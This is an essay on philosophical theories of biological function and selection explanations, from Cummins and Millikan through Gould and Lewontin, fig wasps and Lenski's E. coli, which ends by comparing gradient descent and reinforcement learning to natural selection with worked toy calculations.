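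Cummins also noted that biologists' claims about survival depend on causal-role explanations. We can say that the vacuole helps a cell survive only because we know what it enables the cell to do. Someone who explains a trait by selection therefore needs a causal-role explanation as well. McClamrock agreed that the main purpose of analysing functions is to explain capacities in this way, and objected only to Cummins's claim that functions cannot also help explain why a trait is present.

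### Two meanings of "selected effects"

Cummins used the phrase "selected-effects" for theories, such as Hempel's, in which the philosopher selects some of an item's effects as its functions because they contribute to some condition of the larger system, such as its health. In *Function without purpose*, Amundson and Lauder use "selected effect" for the theory that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. That is now the usual meaning and the one used here.

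A reader who misses the change may think Cummins refuted a theory he wasn't discussing. He objected, for example, that "proper working order" explains nothing, because to be in working order is just to perform one's functions. If we identify the heart's function by its contribution to the animal's proper working, we then need to know the animal's function, and so on. This is a good objection to Hempel, but it doesn't apply to a theory that identifies the heart's function by what hearts did for the animal's ancestors, since that theory doesn't require the animal to have a function.

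He also considered the view that a part's function is whatever it does to help the species survive. This view handles some awkward cases well. Certain salmon die from reproducing, so the function of their reproductive organs cannot be to keep them healthy, but those organs obviously help the species survive. Cummins objected that if flying stopped helping pigeons, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators, we would still say that the function of their wings is to enable them to fly. McClamrock replied that this counts only against a theory about present usefulness, since flying certainly helped pigeons in the past.

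Wings also illustrate how a trait's function can change. McClamrock suggested that the earliest wing-like structures probably regulated temperature and only later helped animals move, first on the ground and eventually in the air. Flight helps explain the size, musculature and other features of today's wings, but not why those first structures appeared. So "why do pigeons have wings?" may need different answers for different periods of their history.

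### Millikan and Neander

The philosopher Garson uses zebras to show what is puzzling about Wright's formula. The leading theory is that stripes deter biting flies, and biologists often say that zebras have stripes for this reason. But deterring flies is an effect of the stripes, and it is hard to see how an effect could explain its own cause. Selected-effect theorists reply that the effect of earlier zebras' stripes explains why today's zebras have them. The earlier stripes deterred flies, so those zebras left more foals than plainer ones, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

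Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gave a general definition along these lines. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and if it exists partly because they did. An item can also inherit a function from the device that produced it. The definition covers organs, but also learned behaviour, customs and words, as long as people or animals keep reproducing these because earlier copies worked.

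Some critics thought the definition couldn't be right because William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, when nobody had heard of natural selection. Millikan replied that she was defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. People could likewise recognise gold long before chemists discovered that it is the element with atomic number 79. Neander defended a very similar theory in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), but she thought Millikan had been wrong to give up on analysing the concept. For Neander it was enough that modern biologists use "function" to mean the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, whatever Harvey may have meant.

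Millikan's best argument is that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. Cummins required a part to be capable of performing its function, but a badly diseased heart cannot pump, and it is still supposed to pump because it is a copy of earlier hearts that did. Millikan also thought Cummins's definition gave functions to things that have no purpose. Under that definition, clouds have the function of making rain in an explanation of how soil stays moist, but making rain is not their purpose.

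Her own definition has an awkward consequence, which she accepted. If molecules drifting at random happened to form an exact double of you, it would have an organ that looks like your heart and pumps exactly as yours does. By her definition that organ would have no function, because it is not a copy of anything. This is less absurd than many people find it if we want a trait's function to explain why the trait is there, since what earlier hearts did doesn't explain why the double has one. We can still explain how the double stays alive by the heart's contribution to circulation, as Cummins would.

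Both notions of function are useful, and they answer different questions. Millikan later considered it pointless to argue over the single correct analysis of function, and treated Cummins's notion as useful to biology alongside her own. The selected-effect theory still has opponents. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise it at length in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), though they acknowledge that it is the most widely accepted of the theories that define functions by their history.

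If "function" means the effect for which selection kept a trait, then it is true by definition that a trait is there because of its function. But no definition can establish that selection kept hearts because they pump blood, or that selection can explain why any trait is there. To answer Cummins, we have to look at what selection does.

### Sober, Neander and the individual

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober built in part on Cummins and asked whether selection explains why an individual has a trait. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room can read at that level, but it doesn't explain why any one of them, say Sam, can. Sam can read because of his teachers, his parents and the books he was given. Without the rule, there would have been other children in the room, but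 Sam would have read just as well.

Sober thought that natural selection, like the rule, explains why a population consists of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it. A particular wolf has long legs because it inherited certain genes and developed normally.

In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) carefully restates Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it does, as opposed to that same individual having different ones. Selection affects which wolves become parents, but different parents would have had different cubs. On a common view of identity, a wolf could not have been born to other parents and still been the same wolf. So selection affected which wolves came to exist, but it doesn't follow that it gave a particular wolf longer legs than that wolf would otherwise have had. Helgeson argues that Bence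 Nanay, a prominent critic of Sober, did not address this claim.

Neander objected in 1988, and again in 1995, that Sober had treated selection as a sieve, which only removes things. Selection can also spread the early steps towards a complex trait, which makes the later steps more likely.

Suppose a trait needs mutation A and then mutation B, in a population of 100,000. B occurs in one birth in a million. If only 10 individuals in each generation carry A, the chance that B turns up in at least one of them is about

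$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

per generation, so on average we would wait 100,000 generations for the combination. If A helps its carriers and spreads to the whole population, the chance is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

and we would wait about ten or eleven generations. The mutation rate for B is the same in both cases. Selection has made the combination thousands of times more likely to appear, simply by multiplying the individuals in which it could.

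Neander is right that selection can help to explain how a complex trait arose at all, and Cummins's remark about trimming the set misses this. Even if selection never alters a plan, it affects which plans are around for mutations to alter. But her argument that selection also helps to explain why an individual has the trait is weaker. Sober replied in 1995 by defending his original claim that selection explains how traits are distributed in a population. He can accept the arithmetic, which shows that some animal or other was likely to have both A and B. It doesn't show that a particular animal would have lacked them if selection had gone differently, since that animal would then probably never have been born.

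We could trace the causes instead. A wolf's long legs helped her catch enough deer to survive a hard winter, and the next spring she had a long-legged cub. Her long legs are among the causes of the cub's long legs, because they helped her survive to have it. But her survival is equally a cause of its tail and everything else about it. Her *genes* explain why it has long legs in particular. Across the whole population, selection does single out leg length, because the share of long-legged wolves rises while most other traits stay the same.

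I think Sober is right if we read his question as strictly as he does, but people rarely ask it that strictly. Suppose a visitor to the classroom points to a desk and asks why the child sitting there can read. She doesn't know Sam, and would have asked the same question about any child at that desk. The admission rule answers her question. Likewise, a naturalist who finds a wolf in a trap and asks why it has such long legs may want to know why any wolf he was likely to find there would have them.

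Wright's formula still holds if "there" means "in the population". Biologists who say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies are talking about zebras in general, and Sober never denied that selection could explain why a trait is common in a population.

### Cummins's return to the question in 2002

In *Neo-teleology* (2002), Cummins attacked even the claim about populations. He called the popular view that we have hearts because hearts are for circulating blood "neo-teleology". On this view, natural selection explains how this can be so, since traits spread because of their functions. He argued that this view trivialises natural selection.

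His argument begins from the fact that selection requires variation. Suppose that the animals in a population have hearts of three kinds, which pump four, five and six litres a minute, and that the animals with the strongest hearts leave the most offspring. Eventually all the hearts pump six litres. All three kinds pumped blood, so they had the same function, and that function cannot explain why one kind replaced the others. The six-litre heart spread because it pumped *better*.

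This argument is better than the one about trimming the set, because it starts from the premise that selection explains changes in populations and addresses what exactly selection explains. Complex organs don't appear all at once, so for most of the heart's history, selection must have been among animals that already had hearts. "Because it pumps blood" is too crude to explain what happened over that period. It doesn't explain why mammal hearts have four chambers and fish hearts have two.

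But the argument proves less than Cummins wanted. The woman won because she ran faster, and we cannot say this without mentioning running. If the six-litre hearts had spread because they were lighter, or because the same genes gave the animals thicker fur, the explanation would have had nothing to do with pumping. So when biologists say selection favoured hearts for pumping, they rule out other explanations, even if they don't say how much better one heart pumped than another.

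Some variants also lack the function. Mutations still produce embryos that die because their hearts are too defective. Without this selection, defects would accumulate, and after enough generations many animals would have no working heart. Working hearts are therefore still there partly because they pump and the hearts selected against do not. A trait can also spread in competition with variants that lack its function altogether. If zebras' ancestors included plain animals that did nothing to deter flies, then deterring flies is what distinguished the striped animals from the plain ones.

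In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller distinguishes two theories that philosophers had been conflating. The strong theory requires that selection favoured the trait for the effect. The weak theory, which Buller prefers, requires only that the effect helped the organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce, and so to pass the trait on. Pumping blood meets the weak requirement, and so still counts as the heart's function, even if every animal's heart pumped equally well. But selection would then not have favoured hearts for their pumping, and we would be explaining the heart's presence by inheritance from ancestors that it kept alive.

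Cummins's 2002 argument therefore still allows selection explanations, but anyone who gives one has to say what the alternatives were. If stripes spread among unstriped animals, then deterring flies may explain why zebras are striped. To explain why the stripes are narrow, a biologist would also need evidence that some animals once had wider stripes and that flies bit them more often.

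## 1979–2010: telling a real adaptation from a story made up afterwards

Biologists often explain a trait by selection without asking what else could have produced it. Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised their colleagues for this habit in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Stephen Jay Gould was a palaeontologist, and Lewontin was the geneticist whose three conditions for natural selection had become standard.

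"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with the dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. The dome rests on four rounded arches, and wherever two of them meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. These spaces would be there whether or not anyone had a use for them, and the artists decorated what was there. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrow corner. The picture fits so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels to hold it.

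Gould and Lewontin thought biologists regularly made the visitor's mistake by dividing an animal into parts and explaining each part as the best design for some job. When a part was plainly not the best design, biologists called it a compromise with the needs of other parts. Gould and Lewontin called this approach the adaptationist programme and compared it to the reasoning of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses were made to carry spectacles.

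A Boston museum, for instance, suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it stand up. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so the question is why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs, in which case no use the animal found for them would explain their size.

### Alternatives to an adaptive story

Gould and Lewontin didn't deny that selection was the most important cause of evolution. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, later said that their target was the belief that it accounts for everything about an organism's form. They listed other possibilities that a biologist should consider:

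| Possibility | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Chance made a gene more or less common. | A few immigrants found a new population and happen to carry an unusual mix of genes. |
| Byproduct | Selection acted on something else, and the trait came with it. | Selecting mice for body size alone also changes the size of their brains. |
| Direct effect of surroundings | The organism grew that way in response to local conditions. | Genetically identical members of a colony grow into different shapes in different places. |
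| Several good solutions | Selection favoured a result, but history settled how the animals got there. | Land snails in the Bahamas reach a white, thick, squat shell by 12 different combinations of growth patterns. |
| Later use | The organism found a use for something it already had. | Even if blushing attracts mates, that doesn't explain why blood is red. |
| Constraint | The body plan left few ways to change. | No insect is as large as an elephant. |

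Drift matters even when a trait is useful. If a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage of $s$, the chance that it will establish itself in the population is only about $2s$. The wolves' long legs gave them a 10 per cent advantage, so the mutation had roughly one chance in five. Otherwise, the first few long-legged wolves would die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons, and the mutation would disappear. So we can't assume that a useful trait was bound to evolve.

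### The bluebirds

Gould and Lewontin's best evidence of careless explanation was a study of mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, ten days apart. The first time, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates. The later times, they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash explained that a rival was a threat only before the eggs were laid, when the rival might still father the chicks.

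The explanation is plausible, but the same two males saw the same dummy three times and may have learned that it was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Morton and colleagues then repeated the study, with some changes, on eastern bluebirds. The males never attacked their mates at any stage. Morton and colleagues suggested that females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another, whereas Barash's males easily could. They had now explained both results by selection, and could have explained almost any other result the same way. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

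### How adaptationists replied

Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, replied in 1983. He argued that nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance, so biologists should try explanations by selection first and fall back on chance only when these fail. On this view, it is reasonable to replace one failed adaptive explanation with another, just as doctors who rule out one cause of a disease look for another.

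This is good advice for starting out, but it doesn't tell a biologist when to stop looking for an adaptation. It also treats chance as the only alternative to adaptation. A trait can also be a byproduct of other changes, and we can test that explanation. If the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* shrank because its head and hind legs grew, we should see a similar relation between these parts in related animals.

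John Maynard Smith had offered a better defence in 1978. He argued that biologists who calculate the best possible behaviour for an animal are testing a particular claim about what the animal gains and what limits it. They assume that selection has favoured good solutions, and do not test whether selection always produces the best behaviour. If the animal does something else, they have got the gains or the limits wrong. This defence works as long as the claim is specific enough for observations to show that it is wrong.

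The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the church example in 1995. He pointed out that builders had other ways of filling the corners under a dome, and argued that they may have chosen smooth curved triangles because these were good surfaces for mosaics. A dome on arches needs something in the corners, but that doesn't explain why builders chose this particular shape. So whether a feature is a byproduct also depends on what the alternatives were.

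### Selection for and selection of

In 1984 Sober gave biologists and philosophers a clearer way to describe byproducts. He used a toy containing balls of three sizes and a stack of disks, with the largest holes in the top disk and the smallest in the bottom one. When you shake the toy, the large balls stay at the top, the middle-sized ones stop partway, and the small ones fall to the bottom. The small balls all happen to be green, the middle-sized ones yellow and the large ones red.

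The balls that reach the bottom are both small and green, so there is selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls. But there is selection *for* small size only, because size is what let them through. Painting the balls different colours would not change which ones reached the bottom.

There is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait when having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. Hearts thump as they pump, so there was selection of thumping, but selection only for pumping. This distinction makes the selected-effect theory of function more precise.

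Geneticists already knew that one gene could change two traits, like the wolves' legs and coats. A gene can also become common because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome, so animals usually inherit both.

### Fodor's frogs

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism* (2008), argued that natural selection could not support this distinction. If nearly all the small dark dots around a pond are flies, then a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at dark dots will catch the same meals. The same frogs would survive whether selection was for snapping at flies or for snapping at dark dots.

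Fodor thought there was no such difficulty when a person does the selecting. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones that fetch the best price happen to have the most elaborate roots, she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor thought only a law about which traits do better could settle which trait was selected for. He denied that there were any such laws, because whether it is better to be big or small, for example, depends on the animal and where it lives.

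Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded this argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They concluded that biologists could trace the history of individual traits but could have no general theory of how traits evolve.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that selection for a trait is causal. If there is a fact about what caused some animals to survive better, then there is a fact about what there was selection for, and it doesn't depend on a mind or a law. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply in their review of the book. A dark colour helped some moths to reproduce, and no further mechanism had to pick it out from the other traits those moths shared, just as the disks in Sober's toy don't have to recognise size.

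We can often find the cause by intervening. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes muffling the heart's noise while letting the heart pump, then stopping the pumping while keeping the noise. If two genes always occur together in the wild, a geneticist can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how the animals do.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that they had never denied any of this. In an update for the paperback, they agreed that there is a fact about which trait causes success, and that scientists can discover it by experiment. In a reply to letters quoted on the blog Unspeak, Fodor had already granted that we could distinguish selection for being white from selection for matching the surroundings by asking how polar bears would do somewhere orange. They objected that natural selection cannot run experiments, so the theory doesn't explain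 how selection itself could distinguish the traits.

They also objected to Sober's definition. If "there was selection for dark wings" just means that dark wings caused moths to do better, then we can't explain the selection by saying that dark wings caused moths to do better. They are right, but biologists usually want to explain why most of the moths are dark now. The survival of earlier dark moths explains this, if their offspring inherited the colour.

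The frogs are less of a puzzle if we ask about causes. A frog that ate only dark, dot-like metal pellets would starve, while one that ate beetles as nourishing as its usual prey would do well. So catching food helped frogs survive, and snapping at dark dots helped because it usually got them food. These are two steps in one causal chain, and a biologist can accept both. Fodor's argument does show that we couldn't learn this just from a record of which frogs survived. We would need an experiment, or a pond where some dark dots aren't food or some food doesn't look like a dark dot. When the animals are long dead, experiments on living ones help only if we have reason to think that the same things mattered to their ancestors.

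Sober also thought there were laws of the kind Fodor wanted, although biologists call them models. Many describe what selection will favour under stated conditions, though there is no law that big animals do better than small ones. His example came from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. If animals mate at random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and there are more males than females, then selection favours parents who produce daughters. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average.

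Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that there seemed to be no examples of such laws, and that any that existed would have to be hopelessly complicated. Fisher's model of the sex ratio is a fairly simple example. Sober regards it as a mathematical truth once all its conditions are stated, so no observation could refute it. We can observe whether a particular species meets those conditions, and whether its sex ratio is what the model implies.

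### A prediction about fig wasps

In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton worked out what should happen when mating is not random, as in fig wasps. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there. Their offspring mate with each other inside the fig, and then the young females fly off to find other figs. If only one mother laid eggs in the fig, her sons compete only with their brothers. A few sons can fertilise all their sisters, so producing more would waste eggs.

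Suppose that $n$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a fig. One of them makes a share $x$ of her offspring male, and each of the others makes a share $s$ male. Her success, relative to the number of eggs she lays, is

$$W(x) = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)s}\,\bigl[\,n - x-(n-1)s\,\bigr].$$

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females that her sons can expect to mate with, which is all the females in the fig multiplied by her sons' share of the males. If there are two mothers and both make half their offspring male, each scores 1. If one of them switches to a quarter, she scores about 1.17, so selection favours the switch. Nobody can gain by switching once every mother makes the share

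$$s = \frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

The formula gives a share of sons of 0.25 for two mothers, 0.40 for five and 0.45 for ten. As the number of mothers grows, the share approaches one half, as expected from Fisher's reasoning. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Edward Allen Herre tested Hamilton's theory on fig wasps in Panama and published the results in 1985. The dead mothers stay in the fig, so he could count them and compare their number with the sex ratio of their offspring. The share of males rose with the number of mothers, as the theory implied, though it didn't match the simple formula exactly.

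Inbreeding accounts for part of the difference. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. This should favour even fewer sons. Herre found that more inbred species did have fewer sons for the same number of mothers. In a larger study in 1987, he also found that species in which the number of mothers in a fig regularly varied were better at adjusting the proportion of sons to that number.

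Hamilton already knew that various small insects in which brothers mate with sisters produce mostly daughters, so he didn't predict that. But his formula also implied that the share of sons should rise with the number of mothers laying in a fig, and Herre could have found that it stayed the same or fell. The bluebird story lacked a prediction that could fail in this way. Herre's result doesn't show how a wasp adjusts the share of sons. She might detect the other mothers, or she might lay her sons first and run out of room for daughters when the fig is crowded.

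### Citrate in one population out of twelve

Selection can also explain a trait that nobody could have predicted. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions. Every day he or a colleague moved a hundredth of each population to a flask of fresh food, where it doubled between six and seven times to return to its former size. Every 500 generations they froze a sample of each population, which they could later thaw and grow again.

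The flasks contained a little glucose as food and a good deal of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate. By generation 31,500, some cells in one population could use it, and their descendants soon made the flask much cloudier than the others.

These cells did well because they could eat citrate, which no other cell could. The other eleven populations had the same unused food but didn't benefit from it, because no citrate-eating cell had appeared in them. Selection explains why the ability spread once it existed, but not why it appeared in that population, or why it appeared so late.

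In a 2008 paper, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any of the populations, or this population might have acquired an earlier mutation that made the last step easier. To find out which, they thawed cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Old and recent cells should have been equally likely to start using citrate if it took only one rare mutation, but recent cells should have done so more often if an earlier mutation had helped.

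They ran three sets of replays:

| Set | Populations started | Populations that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |
| Total | 3,212 | 17 |

All seventeen came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Blount and his colleagues also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain and 9 trillion descendants of 60 cells from the first 15,000 generations. None could use citrate. They concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made the ability easier to evolve. The replays didn't show what this change was, or whether it had spread by chance or because selection favoured it for some other reason.

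Only about one replay in 200 produced citrate use, so anyone asked beforehand about a particular population should have bet against it, much as Scriven's doctor should have bet against paresis. Blount and his colleagues thought of their explanation only after they knew what had happened. But it implied something they didn't yet know about the frozen cells, and the replays could have disproved it.

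### When known facts support a theory

Many scientists think a theory gets more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author already knew. It is hard to see why, since Herre's counts would be the same, and would have the same logical relation to Hamilton's formula, if Herre had made them in 1960 and Hamilton had read them before writing the formula.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered an answer in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A scientist who already has the data can overfit a theory to them, so that it captures the accidents of those measurements as well as any real pattern. For example, a wiggly curve drawn through every point on a graph will usually predict the next point less accurately than a smooth curve that misses most of them.

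Hitchcock and Sober drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate how well a model will predict new data from the same source:

$$\text{score} = \ln L - k,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model, at its best fit, gives to the known data, and $k$ is how many numbers we were free to adjust to get that fit. Suppose that we fit two curves to the sex ratios in some figs. One has two adjustable numbers and $\ln L = -30$, and the other has eight and $\ln L = -27$. The second fits the known figs better, but the scores are $-32$ and $-35$, so we should expect the first to do better on new figs.

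Someone who predicts data before seeing them can't have overfitted her theory to those data. This is why a successful prediction is reassuring, especially when we don't know how she arrived at the theory. But if we can see how she built it, and check that it isn't more complicated than the data justify, it no longer matters whether the theory or the data came first. Hamilton's formula has no adjustable numbers that could be fitted to the wasp data, so Herre's counts would support it just as well if Hamilton had written it after seeing them.

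We can ask how much freedom a storyteller had even when the story, like this one about bluebirds, has no adjustable numbers to count. Morton and colleagues explained two opposite results by supposing that unmated females were common in one species and scarce in the other. They could have chosen those suppositions to suit any pair of results. They would not have had that freedom if someone had first counted the unmated females in both species.

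## 2020–2025: how far gradient descent works like natural selection

A network in training doesn't reproduce as wasps and bacteria do, but people can train one by changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that help. This looks much more like natural selection than gradient descent does, because gradient descent uses slopes to calculate which way to move each weight, and nothing seems to compete. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the two methods move the weights in the same direction on average, provided the random changes are small enough.

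### Random mutations that add up to a gradient

The training program mutates the network by adding a random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The program then measures how much the loss $L$ has changed and keeps the mutated network with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,\Delta L}\right).$$

A mutation that lowers the loss always stays, and one that raises it sometimes does. If a mutation doesn't stay, the network goes back to its old weights. The higher the number $\beta$, the less often mutations that raise the loss stay. A mutation that raises the loss by 0.1 has an 82 per cent chance of staying when $\beta$ is 2, but less than 1 per cent when $\beta$ is 50.

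Over very small distances, the loss is like a smooth hillside, and only the uphill or downhill part of a movement changes it. Let $g$ be the steepness of the slope and $u$ the distance a mutation moves the network uphill (negative if downhill). Then $\Delta L \approx gu$, and $u$ also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Movements across the slope don't affect the test and are equally likely in either direction, so they average out.

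If the program kept every mutation, the uphill and downhill movements would cancel too. But it rejects an uphill movement with probability of about $\beta g u$, when that number is small. What remains on average is a downhill movement, equal to the uphill movement that the program threw away:

$$-\int_0^\infty u\cdot\beta g u\;p(u)\,du = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,g,$$

where $p(u)$ is the bell curve. (The average of $u^2$ over the whole curve is $\sigma^2$, and half of that comes from the uphill side.) The average change in the weights is therefore

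$$\overline{\Delta w} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$, the gradient, is the list of slopes for all the weights. This is the rule for gradient descent, with $\beta\sigma^2/2$ as the step size.

If the program keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss, it rejects every uphill movement, and the average becomes

$$-\int_0^\infty u\;p(u)\,du = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx -0.4\,\sigma.$$

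The average step still goes straight downhill, but it is now equally long on steep slopes and gentle ones.

Whitelam and colleagues tried this on a network with 90 weights, trained to reproduce a sine wave. They ran gradient descent once and the strict mutation test 1,000 times. Single mutation runs strayed to either side of gradient descent's path, but their average stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. They got much the same result with a deeper network of 7,489 weights. In a third experiment, the program sometimes kept harmful mutations, and single runs then bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although their average still roughly followed it. The theorem is much less informative about a particular network, which comes from a single run, than about the average over many runs.

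The proof also depends on the mutations being small. With larger ones, the network can still learn but takes a different path, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any practical amount of time.

In the 1990s, physicists showed that two ways of simulating a particle in a force field agree when the steps are small. Whitelam and colleagues applied this result to training by replacing the particle's position with the weights and its energy with the loss. The same kind of equation describes a speck of dust sinking through water, which nobody would call selection, so two processes can follow the same equation on average even when only one of them is selection.

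### From mutation to reproduction

The scheme so far has mutation and a test, but no offspring. We can add offspring by supposing that a cell divides into an exact copy and a slightly mutated one, and that only one of them has descendants, more likely the fitter one. The average surviving mutation then points in the direction in which fitness increases fastest, for the same reason as before.

This also works for a whole population if mutations are so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears. A slightly useful mutation has a chance of about $2s$ of taking over, where $s$ is its advantage, and a harmful one has almost none. If $g$ is now the steepness of fitness, then $s = gu$, and each new mutation moves the population uphill by an average of

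$$\int_0^\infty u\cdot 2gu\;p(u)\,du = g\sigma^2.$$

The movement is again proportional to the slope.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic reached a similar result from a model used in population genetics. Their program tests many random changes of limited size, one at a time, and keeps the best. If the loss is smooth and the changes are small, the best change approaches the gradient step as the number of changes tested grows without limit. In practice that number would have to be enormous. Their formula for random directions implies that in a network with only 100 weights, about one direction in 20 million comes within 60 degrees of straight downhill.

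All these results assume a fixed landscape, in which a given set of genes or weights always has the same fitness or loss. For living things, the landscape often changes with the population. A fig wasp's best share of sons, for example, depends on how many other mothers lay eggs in the same fig and what they do. Genes are also made of discrete letters, so mutations can't be arbitrarily small, and some mutations are more likely than others.

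### Why "equivalence" is too strong

Even under these assumptions, there are good reasons not to call gradient descent and natural selection equivalent. One is that their randomness has different sources. Developers normally use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. Its noise comes from the random choice of examples, whereas the noise in the mutation scheme comes from the mutations.

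Suppose two weights have no effect on the loss averaged over all the data, but any single example pushes both up or both down. They will wander together in stochastic gradient descent but independently in the mutation scheme, because the program draws a separate random number for each weight. This matters for byproducts and drift, because a harmless quirk that training never favoured overall may be explained by which examples happened to be in the network's batches, and a model of random mutation would leave that out.

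Step sizes also differ. Plain gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes, but the strict mutation test doesn't, and other tests would give other step lengths. This objection is weaker, since developers often depart from plain gradient descent. The popular method Adam, for instance, adjusts each weight's step according to its recent slopes, and we would hardly say that a network trained with Adam needs a different kind of explanation. A more serious objection is that the proofs require tiny steps, while Kucharavy and colleagues note that large steps seem critical to how well trained networks handle new examples.

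A population on a ridge between two valleys can also split, with some members going down each side, and the two groups may become separate species. A single network has to go down one side. We can rule out splitting by assuming that the whole population keeps interbreeding, but that leaves out the part of evolution that produced wolves and wasps from a common ancestor.

The theorem is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing that a process can follow a slope on average without anything calculating it. So a biologist can describe a population as climbing towards higher fitness without supposing that its mutations tend to be helpful.

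### Sampled answers as variants

Reinforcement learning is easier to describe as selection, because the model's answers are real variants. Later answers resemble the ones that scored well, although answers have no offspring. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a formal link through a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which each response has a learning weight that grows when the response succeeds. If the weights are treated as shares of a population and the reward as fitness, this model works like selection among individuals with different behaviours.

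Suppose that a chatbot answers in one of two styles. It writes plainly in a tenth of its answers and earns a reward of 1.0 each time, and it writes elaborately in the rest and earns 0.8. In each round of training, the program multiplies each style's share by $e^{\text{reward}}$ and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. If $p$ is the share of plain answers, the next share is

$$p' = \frac{e^{1.0}\,p}{e^{1.0}\,p + e^{0.8}\,(1-p)}.$$

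Only the difference in reward matters, so this is the equation for the long-legged wolves with $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ in place of 1.1. The odds of a plain answer grow by a factor of 1.22 each round. They start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 9 to 1 for the plain style to make up 90 per cent of answers, which is an 81-fold increase. This takes

$$\frac{\ln 81}{0.2} \approx 22 \text{ rounds}.$$

The plain style takes about 46 rounds if it starts with a share of 0.001, but it never appears if it starts at zero, however large its reward would have been.

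To predict that the plain style will make up 90 per cent of answers after 22 rounds, we would need to know both rewards, the starting share, the rule for updating the shares, and that nothing else will interfere. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is in a third style, flattery, which gets a reward of 1.5. Someone who read 1,000 answers before training would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no flattery. Yet flattery would be the most common style by round 14, and by round 22 plain answers would make up less than 2 per cent of the total, instead of the 90 per cent we predicted.

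The updating rule matters just as much. Suppose the program instead gives each style an adjustable score, turns the scores into shares with the usual exponential formula, and uses gradient descent to raise the average reward. The odds of a plain answer then grow at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a rare style gains very slowly. The plain style would take nearly 40 times as long to reach 90 per cent from a starting share of 0.001 as from 0.1, compared with about twice as long under the earlier rule.

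We need to know much less to explain the outcome afterwards. If the plain and elaborate styles were the only two, we need to know only that the chatbot sometimes wrote plainly at the start and that plain answers earned higher rewards. This explains why the plain style displaced the elaborate one, even if nobody recorded the plain style's starting share or the number of rounds. But, as with fitness, we need evidence of the rewards other than the plain style's success. We also need to show that the plain answers were rewarded for their plainness and not, say, because they happened to contain fewer mistakes.

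Hempel could accept this example, since anyone who knew all the facts and the rule beforehand could have predicted the outcome. But the shorter explanation would have supported only a weaker prediction, that plain answers would gain on elaborate ones. We can be right about why one style beat another without being able to predict when it would win, or whether a third style would beat both.

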